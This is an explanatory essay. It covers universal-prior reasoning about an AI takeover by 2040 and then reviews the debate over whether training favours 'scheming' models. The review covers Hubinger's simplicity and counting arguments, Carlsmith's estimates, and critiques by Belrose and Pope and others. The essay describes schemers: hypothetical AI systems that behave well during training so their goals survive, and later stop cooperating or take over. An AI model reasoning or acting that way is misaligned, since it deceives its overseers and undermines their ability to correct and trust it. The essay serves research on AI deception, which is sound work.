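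An older theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins covers predictions about the distant future as well as the next bit. Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that it applies to any two priors that give probability zero to exactly the same events. Universal priors meet this condition once we rescale them so that their probabilities add up to 1. As two forecasters with such priors see more of the same sequence, the largest gap between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero, except on a set of sequences to which both give probability zero. Anna and Ben can therefore both be sure that they would end up agreeing about almost everything if they could keep watching for ever.

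### A limit on the total error

A completely wrong prediction has a squared error of 1, so an expected total of 347 leaves room for hundreds of them, and the theorem doesn't limit when they happen. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, notes that a limit on the total gives no guarantee about the next observation. Simpler problems do allow such guarantees. For independent tosses of a single coin, the typical error after n tosses is around 1/√n, or about one percentage point after 10,000 tosses. But a universal prior must allow for every computable process, including those that behave one way for a million steps and then change. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, accept that this rules out useful statements about the prior's accuracy at a particular time.

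Solomonoff describes someone who asks a prediction system questions about algebra until its errors are small, and then switches to linguistics. The errors grow again, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. A process that can answer questions on both subjects has a longer description than one that can only do algebra, so the limit was higher from the start. K(μ) depends on the whole process, including the part nobody has seen yet. Anna and Ben therefore can't subtract the errors forecasters have made so far from the limit and conclude that few remain.

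Chernov and colleagues do have a limit that takes past data into account. After a record x of n bits, the expected total of future squared errors is at most about

0.35 × (K(μ|x) + K(n)),

plus a constant. The record helps to the extent that it makes the true process easier to describe. For example, suppose the observations are identical copies of a detailed photograph, 512 pixels by 512, with 24 bits of colour for each pixel. If the photograph is incompressible, its complexity is about 6.3 million bits, and Solomonoff's limit allows a total squared error of about 2.2 million. But given one copy, a very short program can describe the whole sequence, so the new limit is only a small constant.

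If people stayed in charge under the same laws of behaviour forever, the future would resemble the photographs, and few errors would remain after a long record. Even then, the limit would be too weak for a single question. Each bit of complexity that the record leaves open adds 0.35 to the total, which is enough for an error of nearly 60 percentage points on one prediction. "AI systems take over by 2040" may come down to one such prediction.

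### Two priors that agree about the past

We can construct two universal priors that assign the same probabilities to everything up to today but very different probabilities to takeover. Let ξ be an ordinary universal prior and x a complete record of the world so far. For simplicity, suppose ξ assigns equal probability to takeover by 2040 and to no takeover by then, given x.

To get Anna's prior, we change only the weights of histories that continue x beyond today. We multiply a history's weight by 1.8 if it includes a takeover by 2040 and by 0.2 if it doesn't. For Ben's prior, we swap the two factors. If w is the weight of x under ξ, the result is as follows.

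| | Ordinary prior | Anna's prior | Ben's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record up to today | w | w | w |
| The record, then takeover by 2040 | 0.5w | 0.9w | 0.1w |
| The record, then no takeover by 2040 | 0.5w | 0.1w | 0.9w |

Both priors are still universal. Each gives every history at least a fifth of its old weight, so every computable hypothesis keeps some weight, and a program can still approximate the new weights from below. The mixing lemma allows far more extreme universal priors, but these two leave the weight given to the past unchanged.

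Anna and Ben give the same probability to the actual record, to every earlier part of it, and to every other possible record of the same length. The evidence so far therefore adds no bits in favour of either prior, and someone who had no preference between them before reading the record should have none afterwards. Anna and Ben would also score the same on questions that history has already settled.

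The convergence theorem still applies. The two priors never differ by more than a factor of 9 on any history, so the expected sum of their squared disagreements is at most ½ × ln 9, or about 1.1. If a single bit records whether a takeover has happened, then just before seeing it Anna assigns takeover a probability of 0.9 and Ben assigns it 0.1. Their squared disagreement is 0.8² = 0.64, well within the limit.

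Shared evidence multiplies Anna's and Ben's odds by the same factor, and if it is strong enough, their probabilities end up close together. Suppose ξ assigns the events between now and 2040 a probability 1,000 times higher if a takeover is coming than if it isn't. Anna's odds rise from 9 to 1 to 9,000 to 1, and Ben's from 1 to 9 to about 111 to 1, so both are now more than 99 per cent sure. If the evidence favours takeover by a factor of only 2, the difference between their priors still matters, with Anna at 95 per cent and Ben at 18.

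### Grue

The construction is related to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the hypotheses predict different colours for the next emerald.

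Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the vocabulary. In ours, "green" is simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions what has been observed so far. But let "bleen" mean blue if already observed and green if not. Someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if already observed and bleen if not, and would think "green" was the strange word because its definition mentions what has been observed.

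Neth makes the same point about programs. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two short lines, while a program that prints ten zeros and then ones forever needs a counter. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" universal machine, the second sequence has the shorter program. After ten zeros, a universal prior based on Python may favour another zero, while a prior based on the gruesome machine favours a one.

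Ben says his future just continues the present. Anna could use a language with a basic word for "run by people until 2035 and by AI systems afterwards". In that language, describing a world that people run throughout requires a date. The language is unnatural, but Ben would need a standard of naturalness to exclude it, and the evidence so far doesn't supply one, because it fits both descriptions.

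### The price of a date

Ben can reply that in any ordinary language, Anna's description has to be longer because it must specify her date. Hutter calculates the effect of this extra length for a sequence that has consisted entirely of ones so far. After n ones, a universal prior gives the next symbol a probability of about 2^-K(n) of being a zero, up to a constant factor. A program that prints n ones and then a zero has to contain n in some form, while a program that prints ones forever doesn't.

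If n is a number around a million with no special pattern, specifying the date takes roughly 20 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. Round numbers take fewer bits. So if each 1 in the sequence stands for a day on which the sun has risen, the prior gives the end of the world a higher probability on day 2^20 than on most days near it. Hutter admits that this looks odd but mentions that people expected major software failures on 1 January 2000 because of the date. The effect is also small in absolute terms. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the chance of a break after 1,000,000 1s with the chance after 982,093, and describe even the higher chance as almost negligible.

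This gives people who already share an ordinary machine a good reason to ignore most arbitrary predictions of sudden change. But it doesn't settle which machine to use, because the constant factor depends on the machine. If 2^-K(n) is one in a million, a factor of 900,000 turns it into 0.9. A machine needs only about 20 bits of bias to produce that factor.

The penalty for specifying a date also mostly disappears when a scenario covers many dates. About 5,000 days remain until the end of 2040. Specifying one of them takes about 12 bits, so a theory that puts the takeover on a particular day has about 1/5,000 of the weight it would have without a date. But "AI systems take over by 2040" includes all 5,000 such theories, and together they have about as much weight as a single theory that leaves the day open. Ben can use the 12 bits against someone who predicts a takeover on 3 March 2034, but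 not against Anna.

### Changes that need no date

Many real changes can be described without a date. Suppose a pan of water starts at 20°C, warms by one degree a minute, and begins to boil after 80 minutes. A theory that includes the heating rate and the boiling point predicts the change at minute 80 without containing the number 80. Until then, it makes the same predictions about boiling as a theory on which water stays liquid at every temperature. Hutter mentions natural processes that follow simple rules in this way, such as the doubling of cells in an early embryo and the timing of solar eclipses.

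The arrival of superhuman AI could be a change of this kind. Suppose that, in Anna's theory, the ability of AI systems to run large organisations doubles every year, and people lose control once it reaches about 1,000 times its present level. The takeover then comes in about ten years, because 2^10 is 1,024. The theory includes a growth rate, a threshold and what happens beyond it, but no date. With faster growth, the same theory would predict an earlier takeover.

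The threshold and the statement that people lose control there still add length to Anna's theory. But Ben's theory also has to cover the period after AI systems pass that level. If he accepts the same growth rate, he needs a rule that keeps people in charge at every level of ability, or one that stops the growth. His rule will be shorter than hers in some languages and longer in others. The record so far covers only the period below the threshold, so they can't use it to determine which rule is right.

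Ben is therefore wrong to treat his theory as the default because it contains no sudden change. A steady trend can have sudden consequences, and a program that models the trend may be shorter if it includes them than if it leaves them out. So the extra length needed to specify a date isn't a reason to reject Anna's theory, though this doesn't show that her theory is simpler.

### Putting all of science first

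Anna and Ben might use knowledge from elsewhere to predict what happens when AI systems pass the threshold, just as someone who has seen other pans boil knows what to expect at 100 degrees. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that background knowledge largely solves the problem of the reference machine. We can supply this knowledge as input without counting its length and measure the conditional complexity of each theory, or we can put it in front of the sequence as if it were earlier data. They regard the two methods as nearly equivalent.

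They accept that when the data are short, some universal machine will predict any finite continuation we choose. But they expect the choice of machine to make little difference to predictions once the data include everything science has discovered, because the data are then very long.

Shared evidence can remove much of the difference between two vocabularies. In an earlier example, Anna's language had a ten-bit command for an agent that plans towards a goal, while Ben's needed 400 bits to write one out. If the shared record contains a trillion bits of text and code, it surely includes a description of such an agent. Ben's program can point to that description in about 40 bits, plus a few more for an instruction to use it. His disadvantage falls from 390 bits to a little over 30, but 30 bits still changes the odds by a factor of about a billion.

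Background knowledge doesn't help in the same way with the two priors that agree about the past. The record x in that construction can already include the whole of science, and the construction works for a record of any length. Even a trillion-bit record, far longer than an 829-bit interpreter, can move Anna and Ben closer together only if it makes takeover much more or much less probable on the prior they both started from.

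Rathmanner and Hutter's claim is true if we fix the machines before the record grows, but Anna and Ben are choosing theirs now. If they had chosen a century ago, without knowing what they would argue about, the data since then could have corrected them both. That would have made some kinds of bias less likely, but not a bias about events that have no precedent in the data.

Anna and Ben may also disagree about which background knowledge is relevant. Anna might compare superhuman AI to the conquest of one society by another with better weapons, while Ben might compare it to the spread of electricity. Their shared evidence includes both events. A universal prior determines how strongly each event bears on the future of AI, but that depends on the lengths of the programs connecting the event to that future, and those lengths depend on the machine.

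### Sequences that keep two predictors apart

Convergence can fail even over an endless sequence. Sterkenburg reports that for every pair of universal predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, who allow exceptions with a total probability of zero. Chernov and colleagues mention a related failure, in which a universal prior's predictions can keep swinging around the true probabilities even on a sequence that is random in a strict technical sense. *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* constructs a prior that does converge on all such sequences, but that prior isn't universal.

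These exceptions probably don't explain why Anna and Ben disagree. Every universal prior learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate, so the predictions of any two such priors eventually converge on that sequence. If the sequence comes from a computable process with an element of chance, the exceptions have probability zero. Anna and Ben's practical difficulty is that they have to make a forecast before 2040.

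### Priors that someone can compute

So far Anna and Ben have used exact universal priors, which nobody can compute. People usually approximate them instead, for instance by running only programs below some length and stopping each after a fixed time. The approximation approaches the exact prior as we raise both limits towards infinity.

Nobody can tell how close an approximation is. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate of a history's weight can only rise. But a prediction is a ratio of two weights, and when both are rising, the ratio can go up or down. Suppose Anna's computer gives takeover a probability of 70 per cent after a week and 30 per cent after two. The figures will eventually settle, but she has no general way to know when. Sterkenburg points out that she needs a rule for when to stop. The method remains impractical if no program can follow the rule, but if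 a program can, the method is an ordinary computable predictor and is no longer guaranteed to learn every computable pattern.

Defenders of universal priors answer the problem of choosing a machine by saying that all universal priors converge, and the problem of incomputability by saying that we can use approximations. Neth argues that the second answer undermines the first, because computable approximations need not converge with one another.

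The argument relies on a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or either one if the probabilities are equal. The predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above ½, so after 20 bits it has given the actual sequence a probability of at most about one in a million. That probability approaches zero as the sequence continues. Yet the sequence follows a simple rule, and a program can generate it by running the predictor and choosing the less probable bit each time.

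Every computable predictor therefore rules out some computable sequence, but different predictors can rule out different ones. Suppose Ben's predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss, while Anna's gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to an endless sequence of zeros. After they both see ten zeros in a row, Anna's odds for endless zeros are 1,024 to 1. Ben still gives endless zeros a probability of zero and expects a one next with probability ½. If the zeros continue, Anna's probability for endless zeros approaches 1 while Ben's stays at zero, so the same evidence drives them towards the greatest possible disagreement about whether the zeros will ever stop.

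Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that shows how general this is. If one prior gives positive probability to an event that another gives zero probability, it must also give positive probability to the two becoming completely polarised as both are updated on more of the same evidence. Accepting only approximations that rule out the same events would prevent this, but they would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences, and a universal prior was meant to leave every computable pattern open.

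A defender might say that Anna's real beliefs follow the exact prior and that she uses the approximation only to calculate. Neth doubts that any physical person or machine can have beliefs that no computer could represent. Even if Anna can, she has to act on the approximate numbers.

The dilemma concerns what the theory can guarantee. Two particular approximations may still converge if both include the process that is actually at work and give it some weight, because both will then learn to predict it. Anna and Ben could agree on a limited set of theories that each takes seriously, and shared evidence would then bring them into agreement as long as the true theory was in the set. But they would have to choose that set by argument, and they would still disagree as long as the theories in it made the same predictions about everything observed so far.

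Sterkenburg also shows that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to a universal machine's prior if we design the machine and choose the limits on length and running time to suit the predictor. So if Anna's computer gives takeover a probability of 90 per cent and Ben's gives it 10, Anna and Ben can both correctly say that they are approximating a universal prior.

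## The argument that training favours schemers because their goals are simpler

Anna would do better to defend a theory of how AI systems behave than to call her whole scenario simple. Part of such a theory could be the well-known argument that training tends to produce simple algorithms, and that a schemer's algorithm can be simpler than an honest system's because a schemer can have a very simple goal, so training is likely to produce schemers. This argument is about the length of the algorithm that a single trained network runs, not the length of a history or a scenario. Even if it succeeds, people might still catch the schemer before it takes over anything.

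Someone who uses a universal prior favours simple hypotheses as a rule of reasoning, but this argument requires a physical process, training, to favour simple goals. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, so that it does better on the training data. Many settings of the parameters would do equally well, and a learning method's tendency to pick some of them over others is its inductive bias. Whether gradient descent has a bias towards short descriptions, and in which language, depends on how gradient descent works, so Anna and Ben can't decide it by choosing a reference machine.

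### Three kinds of model that pass the same training

The best-known version of this argument comes from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), which borrows an example from Ajeya Cotra, another researcher. Developers train a network to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, then show it the same shapes with the colours swapped. The network could sort them by colour or by shape, since both rules fit the training data perfectly, but in practice it always sorts by colour. Similarly, training could produce either a schemer or an honest system, because the schemer behaves well for as long as training lasts.

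Hubinger's simplicity argument assumes that different training runs all end up with much the same simple solution. He has a separate argument for schemers if the result instead depends heavily on the path a particular run takes. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards the first view of training but took both seriously. He also assumes that training is demanding enough that any successful model fully understands what its developers want.

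Buck Shlegeris uses an analogy to distinguish three kinds of successful model. Suppose God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, so he studies it to find out. Blaise Pascal would rather do something else, perhaps mathematics, but follows it exactly because he is afraid of hell. The Pascals are the schemers. Hubinger first counts the ways to be each kind. There is only one way to be a Christ, several to be a Luther, and a huge number to be a Pascal, because a Pascal can care about almost anything.

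He then gives a more concrete version, in which a model has three parts:

length of the algorithm ≈ world model + optimiser + goal.

The world model contains the model's information about the world, and the optimiser is its procedure for finding actions that achieve a goal. Every successful model needs a good version of both, so Hubinger treats them as equally long in all three cases and compares only the length of the goal. A Christ has to contain the developers' whole objective. A Luther needs only a reliable instruction for finding that objective in its world model, much as a duckling can find its mother by following the first thing it sees. A Pascal needs only the simplest long-term goal.

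Suppose the world model and the optimiser together take a billion bits, the developers' objective takes 10,000, the instruction for finding that objective takes 300, and the simplest long-term goal takes 20. The schemer is then 280 bits shorter than its nearest rival, the model that stores the instruction. If the developers choose a more complicated objective, both the objective and the instruction get longer but the schemer's goal doesn't, so Hubinger expects training to favour schemers eventually. With a very simple objective, their advantage may disappear. This is one reason he thought that models trained only to predict text would probably not be deceptive.

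Hubinger compares only the simplest model of each kind, which he considers a good approximation under a prior that favours simplicity. In the earlier example of seven programs, this shortcut gave the wrong answer, because six longer programs together outweighed the shortest one. If Hubinger is right about the goals, the shortcut doesn't cause that error here, because schemers include both the simplest model and the largest number of models.

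Hubinger grants that schemers do worse on speed. A Christ acts directly on its goal, while a Pascal has to work out each time what the developers want and why it should comply. He thinks this takes computing time but doesn't make the algorithm longer, because the model reaches these conclusions as it runs and doesn't have to store them in its parameters.

Carlsmith is less sure that the extra reasoning adds no complexity to the model, because a schemer has to judge the value of a high score in training and when to stop cooperating, and the machinery for this might need its own parameters. He also doesn't expect real models to divide neatly into a world model, an optimiser and a goal. He regards the extra reasoning as the main argument against schemers among those based only on the finished model.

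### Program length and parameter count

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to measure the simplicity of a network's algorithm. The first, rewriting simplicity, depends on how long the algorithm would be if we rewrote it in a language such as Python. Hubinger mostly has this measure in mind. The second, parameter simplicity, depends on how many parameters the network uses to run the algorithm.

Rewriting simplicity, like other description-length measures, depends on the choice of reference machine, which here means the programming language. Carlsmith notes that people often dismiss this choice because it changes lengths only by a constant, but he can't tell whether the constant matters in this case. It can matter under the bound for a pair, because the 280-bit gap in the illustration above is far smaller than the 1,658 bits assumed earlier for two small languages.

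Parameter simplicity avoids this arbitrary step, because it doesn't require translating the algorithm into another language. Training might also favour it, because parameters that one task doesn't need can be used for others, so a model that uses fewer parameters for each task may score higher. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling account of why simplicity would matter.

People also point out that patterns in the world tend to be simple, so a learner that expects simple patterns does well. Carlsmith doubts that this explains much about goals because, unless some form of moral realism is correct, there is no true goal for the model to discover in the way it could discover how planets move.

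### The cost of pointing at a concept

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save, starting with the number needed to represent a whole concept such as honesty. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1 per cent of them for concepts about as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. Even if a schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving out honesty would save at most about a million, or a millionth of the model's parameters.

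But a schemer still has to understand what its developers mean by honesty in order to imitate it. The relevant quantity is therefore the conditional complexity of the goal, given a world model that already contains these concepts. Once a model understands both "pleasure" and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, it isn't obvious that pursuing the second takes more parameters than pursuing the first, because either goal can consist of a pointer to a concept the model already has.

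Pointers might still differ in length. Carlsmith imagines the model's concepts as entries in a numbered database, with "pleasure" at number 15 and "wabi-sabi" at number 125,355. The first number takes 4 bits to write and the second takes 17. Simpler goals get this 13-bit saving only if concepts that are simpler to store also have lower numbers, and somebody would have to explain why they would.

Carlsmith thinks the argument is stronger if it ignores how complex the concepts are and compares only the lengths of the pointers to them. Suppose that, in a numbered list of concepts, the developers' objective is number 12,634 and getting a high score is number 35,364. If any of the first 100 entries would make a good long-term goal for a schemer, a pointer to it needs at most 7 bits, compared with 14 for the developers' objective and 16 for a high score. On this version, schemers have an advantage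 because many different goals lead to scheming, and training can use whichever is easiest to point to.

To estimate an upper limit on this advantage, Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15. Each can have a different 50-bit label, so efficient labels need no more than 50 bits on average. If the simplest honest goal has a label of roughly average length, and each bit takes one parameter, the schemer's goal needs at most about 50 fewer parameters. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, other things equal, but that the difference may be very small.

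### What fifty bits are worth

If training picked algorithms in proportion to 2^-length, being 50 bits shorter would multiply the schemer's odds over its honest rival by 2^50, or about 10^15. Carlsmith says in a footnote that he doesn't take this rule for granted, though he believes Hubinger has something like it in mind. The two can therefore agree on the number of bits and still disagree completely about how likely schemers are.

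We can generalize the rule so that each extra bit divides an algorithm's chance of being the result by some factor b. In the universal prior, b = 2.

| Factor per bit, b | Odds for the schemer from a 50-bit advantage |
|---|---|
| 1.001 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 1.01 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 117 to 1 |
| 2 | about 1,100,000,000,000,000 to 1 |

The two explanations of why training favours simplicity suggest very different values of b. If the reason is that spare parameters can be used for other things, 50 of them in a trillion hardly matter, and b should be very close to 1. If training instead works like drawing parameter settings at random until one fits the data, each bit that an algorithm requires to have a particular value halves the share of settings that contain it, so b is 2. Experiments are needed to find out how closely gradient descent resembles random drawing. The database example has a 7-bit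 advantage over the developers' objective, which gives odds of 128 to 1 if b is 2 and 1.07 to 1 if b is 1.01.

A large b also leads to a strange prediction. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal for a model with a detailed picture of the world, training should produce models with that goal, even if the developers trained them only to collect gold coins and hydrogen never came up. Carlsmith is sceptical, and points out that most stories about schemers give them goals related to their training, such as collecting gold things for ever. Those goals might be simpler because whatever matters in training becomes simple to point at, but the developers' objective and the score also matter in training, so their pointers would get shorter too.

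Strong pressure towards simple goals might remove the motive for scheming. A schemer cooperates in training so that its goal will survive. But if training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a model whose goal isn't already the simplest will lose that goal whether it cooperates or not. Hubinger answered that such a model could still reason that it should be the kind of model that cooperates, since training might turn out to favour it. Carlsmith replied that a model has no clear reason to expect this if it can tell that its goal isn't the simplest.

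### The parody about addition

Hubinger's first step, counting the Pascals, has attracted more criticism than the rest of his argument. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a version of it that Carlsmith set out. In that version, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, while a schemer can have almost any, so there are more schemers and we should expect training to produce one.

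Belrose and Pope answer with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is false. A network that works properly on new data has to follow a fairly specific rule, while one that overfits, getting the training examples right without learning the pattern behind them, can do almost anything. There are therefore more networks that overfit, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce one.

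They apply this to an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to assign answers to problems is

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828.

About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 assignments give the right answers to the 992 problems in the training data, and nearly all of them are wrong on almost every other problem. A rough calculation with logarithms suggests that about one in 10^185,000,000 gets more than half of the remaining problems right, a share that the software Belrose and Pope used rounded to zero. Networks do learn to add, so training can't be picking an assignment at random.

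Training could also find networks that overfit badly. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data. Some of these networks had parameters close to those of a network found by ordinary training, which got 98.5 per cent of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. The principle works for dice because manufacturers make them to land on each face equally often. If we apply it to all the angles at which a die might come to rest, we will predict that the die often balances on a corner. If we list only "it happens" and "it doesn't" as outcomes, every event gets a probability of one half.

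The philosopher Michael Huemer would save the principle of indifference by applying it only to variables that explain the others. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, we could then treat all goals as equally likely, but not all patterns of behaviour, which would protect the argument about schemers from the parody. Belrose and Pope reply that behaviour is more basic than goals, because a network learns many habits that suit different contexts and a "goal" is a convenient summary of them.

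They conclude that the probability of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. This is a much stronger claim than the parody supports, because the parody shows only that training doesn't pick functions at random. To reach 0.1 per cent, they also need evidence that training works against schemers in particular. They briefly offer some, arguing for example that networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input does, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could scheme without being caught.

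### When "simple" means "likely"

Belrose and Pope also object to the simplicity argument itself. A short description makes a model more probable only in a language where probable models have short descriptions. In such a language, they write, simplicity is "simply another word for likelihood", so nobody can use it to find out what is likely. Carlsmith warned about this trivial kind of simplicity.

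Carlsmith has a similar worry about a theorem that researchers cite to connect simplicity with neural networks. If someone sets a network's parameters at random, the probability that it computes the function f satisfies

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c),

where c doesn't depend on f. To see why, suppose a computer can calculate the probabilities P. Someone who knows them can give f a codeword of about log2(1/P(f)) bits, which is short if f is probable. So K(f) can exceed that length only by about the number of bits needed to describe P, and rearranging gives the bound. But this works for any computable probabilities, including those of a process with no interesting preference for simplicity, so Carlsmith wonders whether the theorem shows much about neural networks. The bound also runs in only one direction. It keeps very complex functions from being probable, but a simple function can be as improbable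 as we like.

The charge of circularity applies to only some simplicity arguments. If we choose the measure first, for example by counting parameters, experiments can test whether training favours low scores. That claim could be false, and so could the claim that schemers score lower. The charge does apply to someone who finds "make paperclips" a simple phrase and concludes that training will probably produce a model whose goal is to make paperclips. The phrase is short in English, but nobody knows how long its counterpart is in a network's parameters.

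Belrose and Pope add a second parody, in which a network that overfits is simple because it can give the same answer to every problem outside the training data. This parody is less convincing because, as Carlsmith replied, a network that fits the training data and then switches to a completely different function doesn't sound simple. It would have to store 992 answers and check whether each new problem is among them, while a network that adds can handle every problem the same way.

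### Counting algorithms instead of functions

Hubinger replied below the essay that the parody counts functions, which is never sound, and that we should count programs, or algorithms, instead. Suppose the training data are points on a straight line. Only one function is the line, while endlessly many memorise the points and do something else in between. But many different programs can produce that one function, because we can take the shortest one and add comments or other useless bits.

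Suppose a network has room for 1,000 bits, and that memorising the training data takes 600 of them while a general rule takes 100. Memorising leaves 400 bits that can have any values, so 2^400 networks memorise. The rule leaves 900 bits free, so 2^900 networks contain it, which is 2^500 times as many, even though the networks that memorise may compute many more distinct functions. The preference for short descriptions comes from counting, as it did when Rathmanner and Hutter started from indifference over all strings of a fixed length.

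By this way of counting, networks should learn to add, so the parody doesn't refute this version of the argument. But this version needs the new premise that schemers fix fewer bits than honest models do. Belrose replied that this is a substantive claim about neural networks and could easily be false. She also objected that training adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and structure stay fixed, so theorems about programs of varying length may not apply.

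In the same exchange, Hubinger conceded that Kolmogorov complexity is a simple framework that gets some things about neural networks badly wrong. He said he would gladly count actual parameter settings instead, but that nobody understands them well enough. He still thought the style of reasoning was sound, but by then he had more hope of settling the question through experiments than through theory, and had shifted his own work toward experiments. Neither side has done the count of parameter settings that would settle their disagreement.

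The researcher Steven Byrnes defended the argument in a comment written after the release of GPT-5. He regards counting goals and comparing their simplicity as two ways of making the same argument. The list of goals a model might have, from "aardvark" and "abacus" onwards, is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness". Equivalently, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". A program that stops at "the goal is" will read whatever random bits come next in memory and treat them as its goal.

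Suppose a model's goal is stored in 40 bits, only one setting of those bits makes the model helpful, and half of all settings would lead to scheming. If the bits are random, the odds are 2^39 to 1 in favour of a schemer, even though no schemer's goal is shorter than the helpful model's. The advantage comes entirely from the number of goals that lead to scheming, and it depends on the bits staying random through training. Byrnes's picture doesn't explain why they would.

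Byrnes argues that training might not correct them, because for a sufficiently capable model that understands its situation, the best way to achieve almost any long-term goal is to give the right answers during training. The training data therefore can't be used to tell those goals apart. Byrnes accepts that much weaker systems don't work like this. He also says that counting arguments would provide negligible evidence if we had other reasons to think that such scheming wasn't a real possibility.

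One reader praised the essay's central point about generalisation and grudgingly rated the essay +9, then cut the rating to +1 because of Byrnes's comment. But the same reader gave a good example in support of Belrose and Pope. A system was trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and it learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this, even though astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted the new data. Byrnes answers that the system was far too limited to scheme, so its success is weak evidence about models that could.

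### What to expect before there is evidence

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith defends a vaguer argument than the one they attack. This argument starts from our ignorance about what training favours. If many kinds of goal lead to scheming, and we have no strong reason to think training avoids them, we should take the possibility of scheming seriously.

He returns to the town where one of a thousand people is a murderer, and asks how they would reason about it. Nobody designed the town to behave like a fair die, but it still seems right to give any particular resident a low probability of being the murderer, and a general rejection of the principle of indifference doesn't explain why.

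In another of Carlsmith's examples, Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, we should give Chinese food a substantial probability. Then we learn that Bob played golf last week, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about the golf, but that gives us little reason to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. Likewise, Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained a network, and that discovering this worry was wrong doesn't make schemers very improbable.

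Belrose and Pope could argue that the absence of overfitting reveals what training favours. They would then need to find a property that honest models and networks that generalise have, but schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but whether schemers are simpler is the original question. Carlsmith agrees with Belrose and Pope that simplicity arguments are ambiguous and weak, and thinks the extra reasoning that schemers must do matters more than their simpler goals. He also says that good direct evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh any counting argument.

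### Restatements since 2024

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, agreed with Belrose and Pope and judged that the counting argument provides roughly zero evidence. More recent critics have mostly disputed the broader claim that AI systems will almost certainly have goals hostile to people because most possible goals are hostile.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds this reasoning in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and compares it to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that random assembly would almost never produce a working protein, but evolution modifies proteins that already work. For example, the proteins we use to see red and green are about 96 per cent similar. The number of useless proteins doesn't matter much if useful ones lie close together. Gyges argues that AI developers also start from existing systems and human-produced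 data, so they aren't drawing a mind at random from all possible minds.

This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on the number of possible minds. But in the simplicity argument, Hubinger already assumes that training searches in a structured way, and proposes that the structure favours short algorithms. Gyges's point about small steps instead challenges Hubinger's assumption that the path of training doesn't affect the result. Gyges claims only that the size of the space of possible minds can't show that disaster is inevitable, not that AI is inherently safe.

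*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, then draw a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) and ask how likely the chord is to be longer than the triangle's sides. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method applies indifference to a different choice, and "random chord" doesn't tell us which method to use. Anna and Ben had the same problem with universal machines, where indifference over input strings gave a different prior for each machine.

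The post is more moderate than Belrose and Pope's essay. In the comments, its author allows that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train AI systems. One commenter proposed counting all the ways to set the parameters of an enormous network, and expected only a vanishing fraction of the settings that produce a superintelligent system to produce a friendly one. The author found this a more reasonable place to start, but replied that hardly any of the DNA strings that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs very often. The author thinks nobody yet knows how hard it is to design a training process that produces friendly systems as reliably as evolution produces legs.

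## What experiments show about simplicity bias in training

The argument that schemers have simpler goals works only if training strongly favours short descriptions. Anna and Ben had to choose a reference machine for their universal prior, but for a neural network the training procedure takes the machine's place, so researchers can measure its bias instead of choosing it. The most careful measurements so far come from networks far too small to have goals.

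### What random networks compute

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that take seven bits as input and return one bit. Such a network has 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a table of 128 output bits, one for each input in a fixed order, describes everything it does. There are 2^128 possible tables, or about 3 × 10^38, and a network with ten layers of 40 units can produce any of them.

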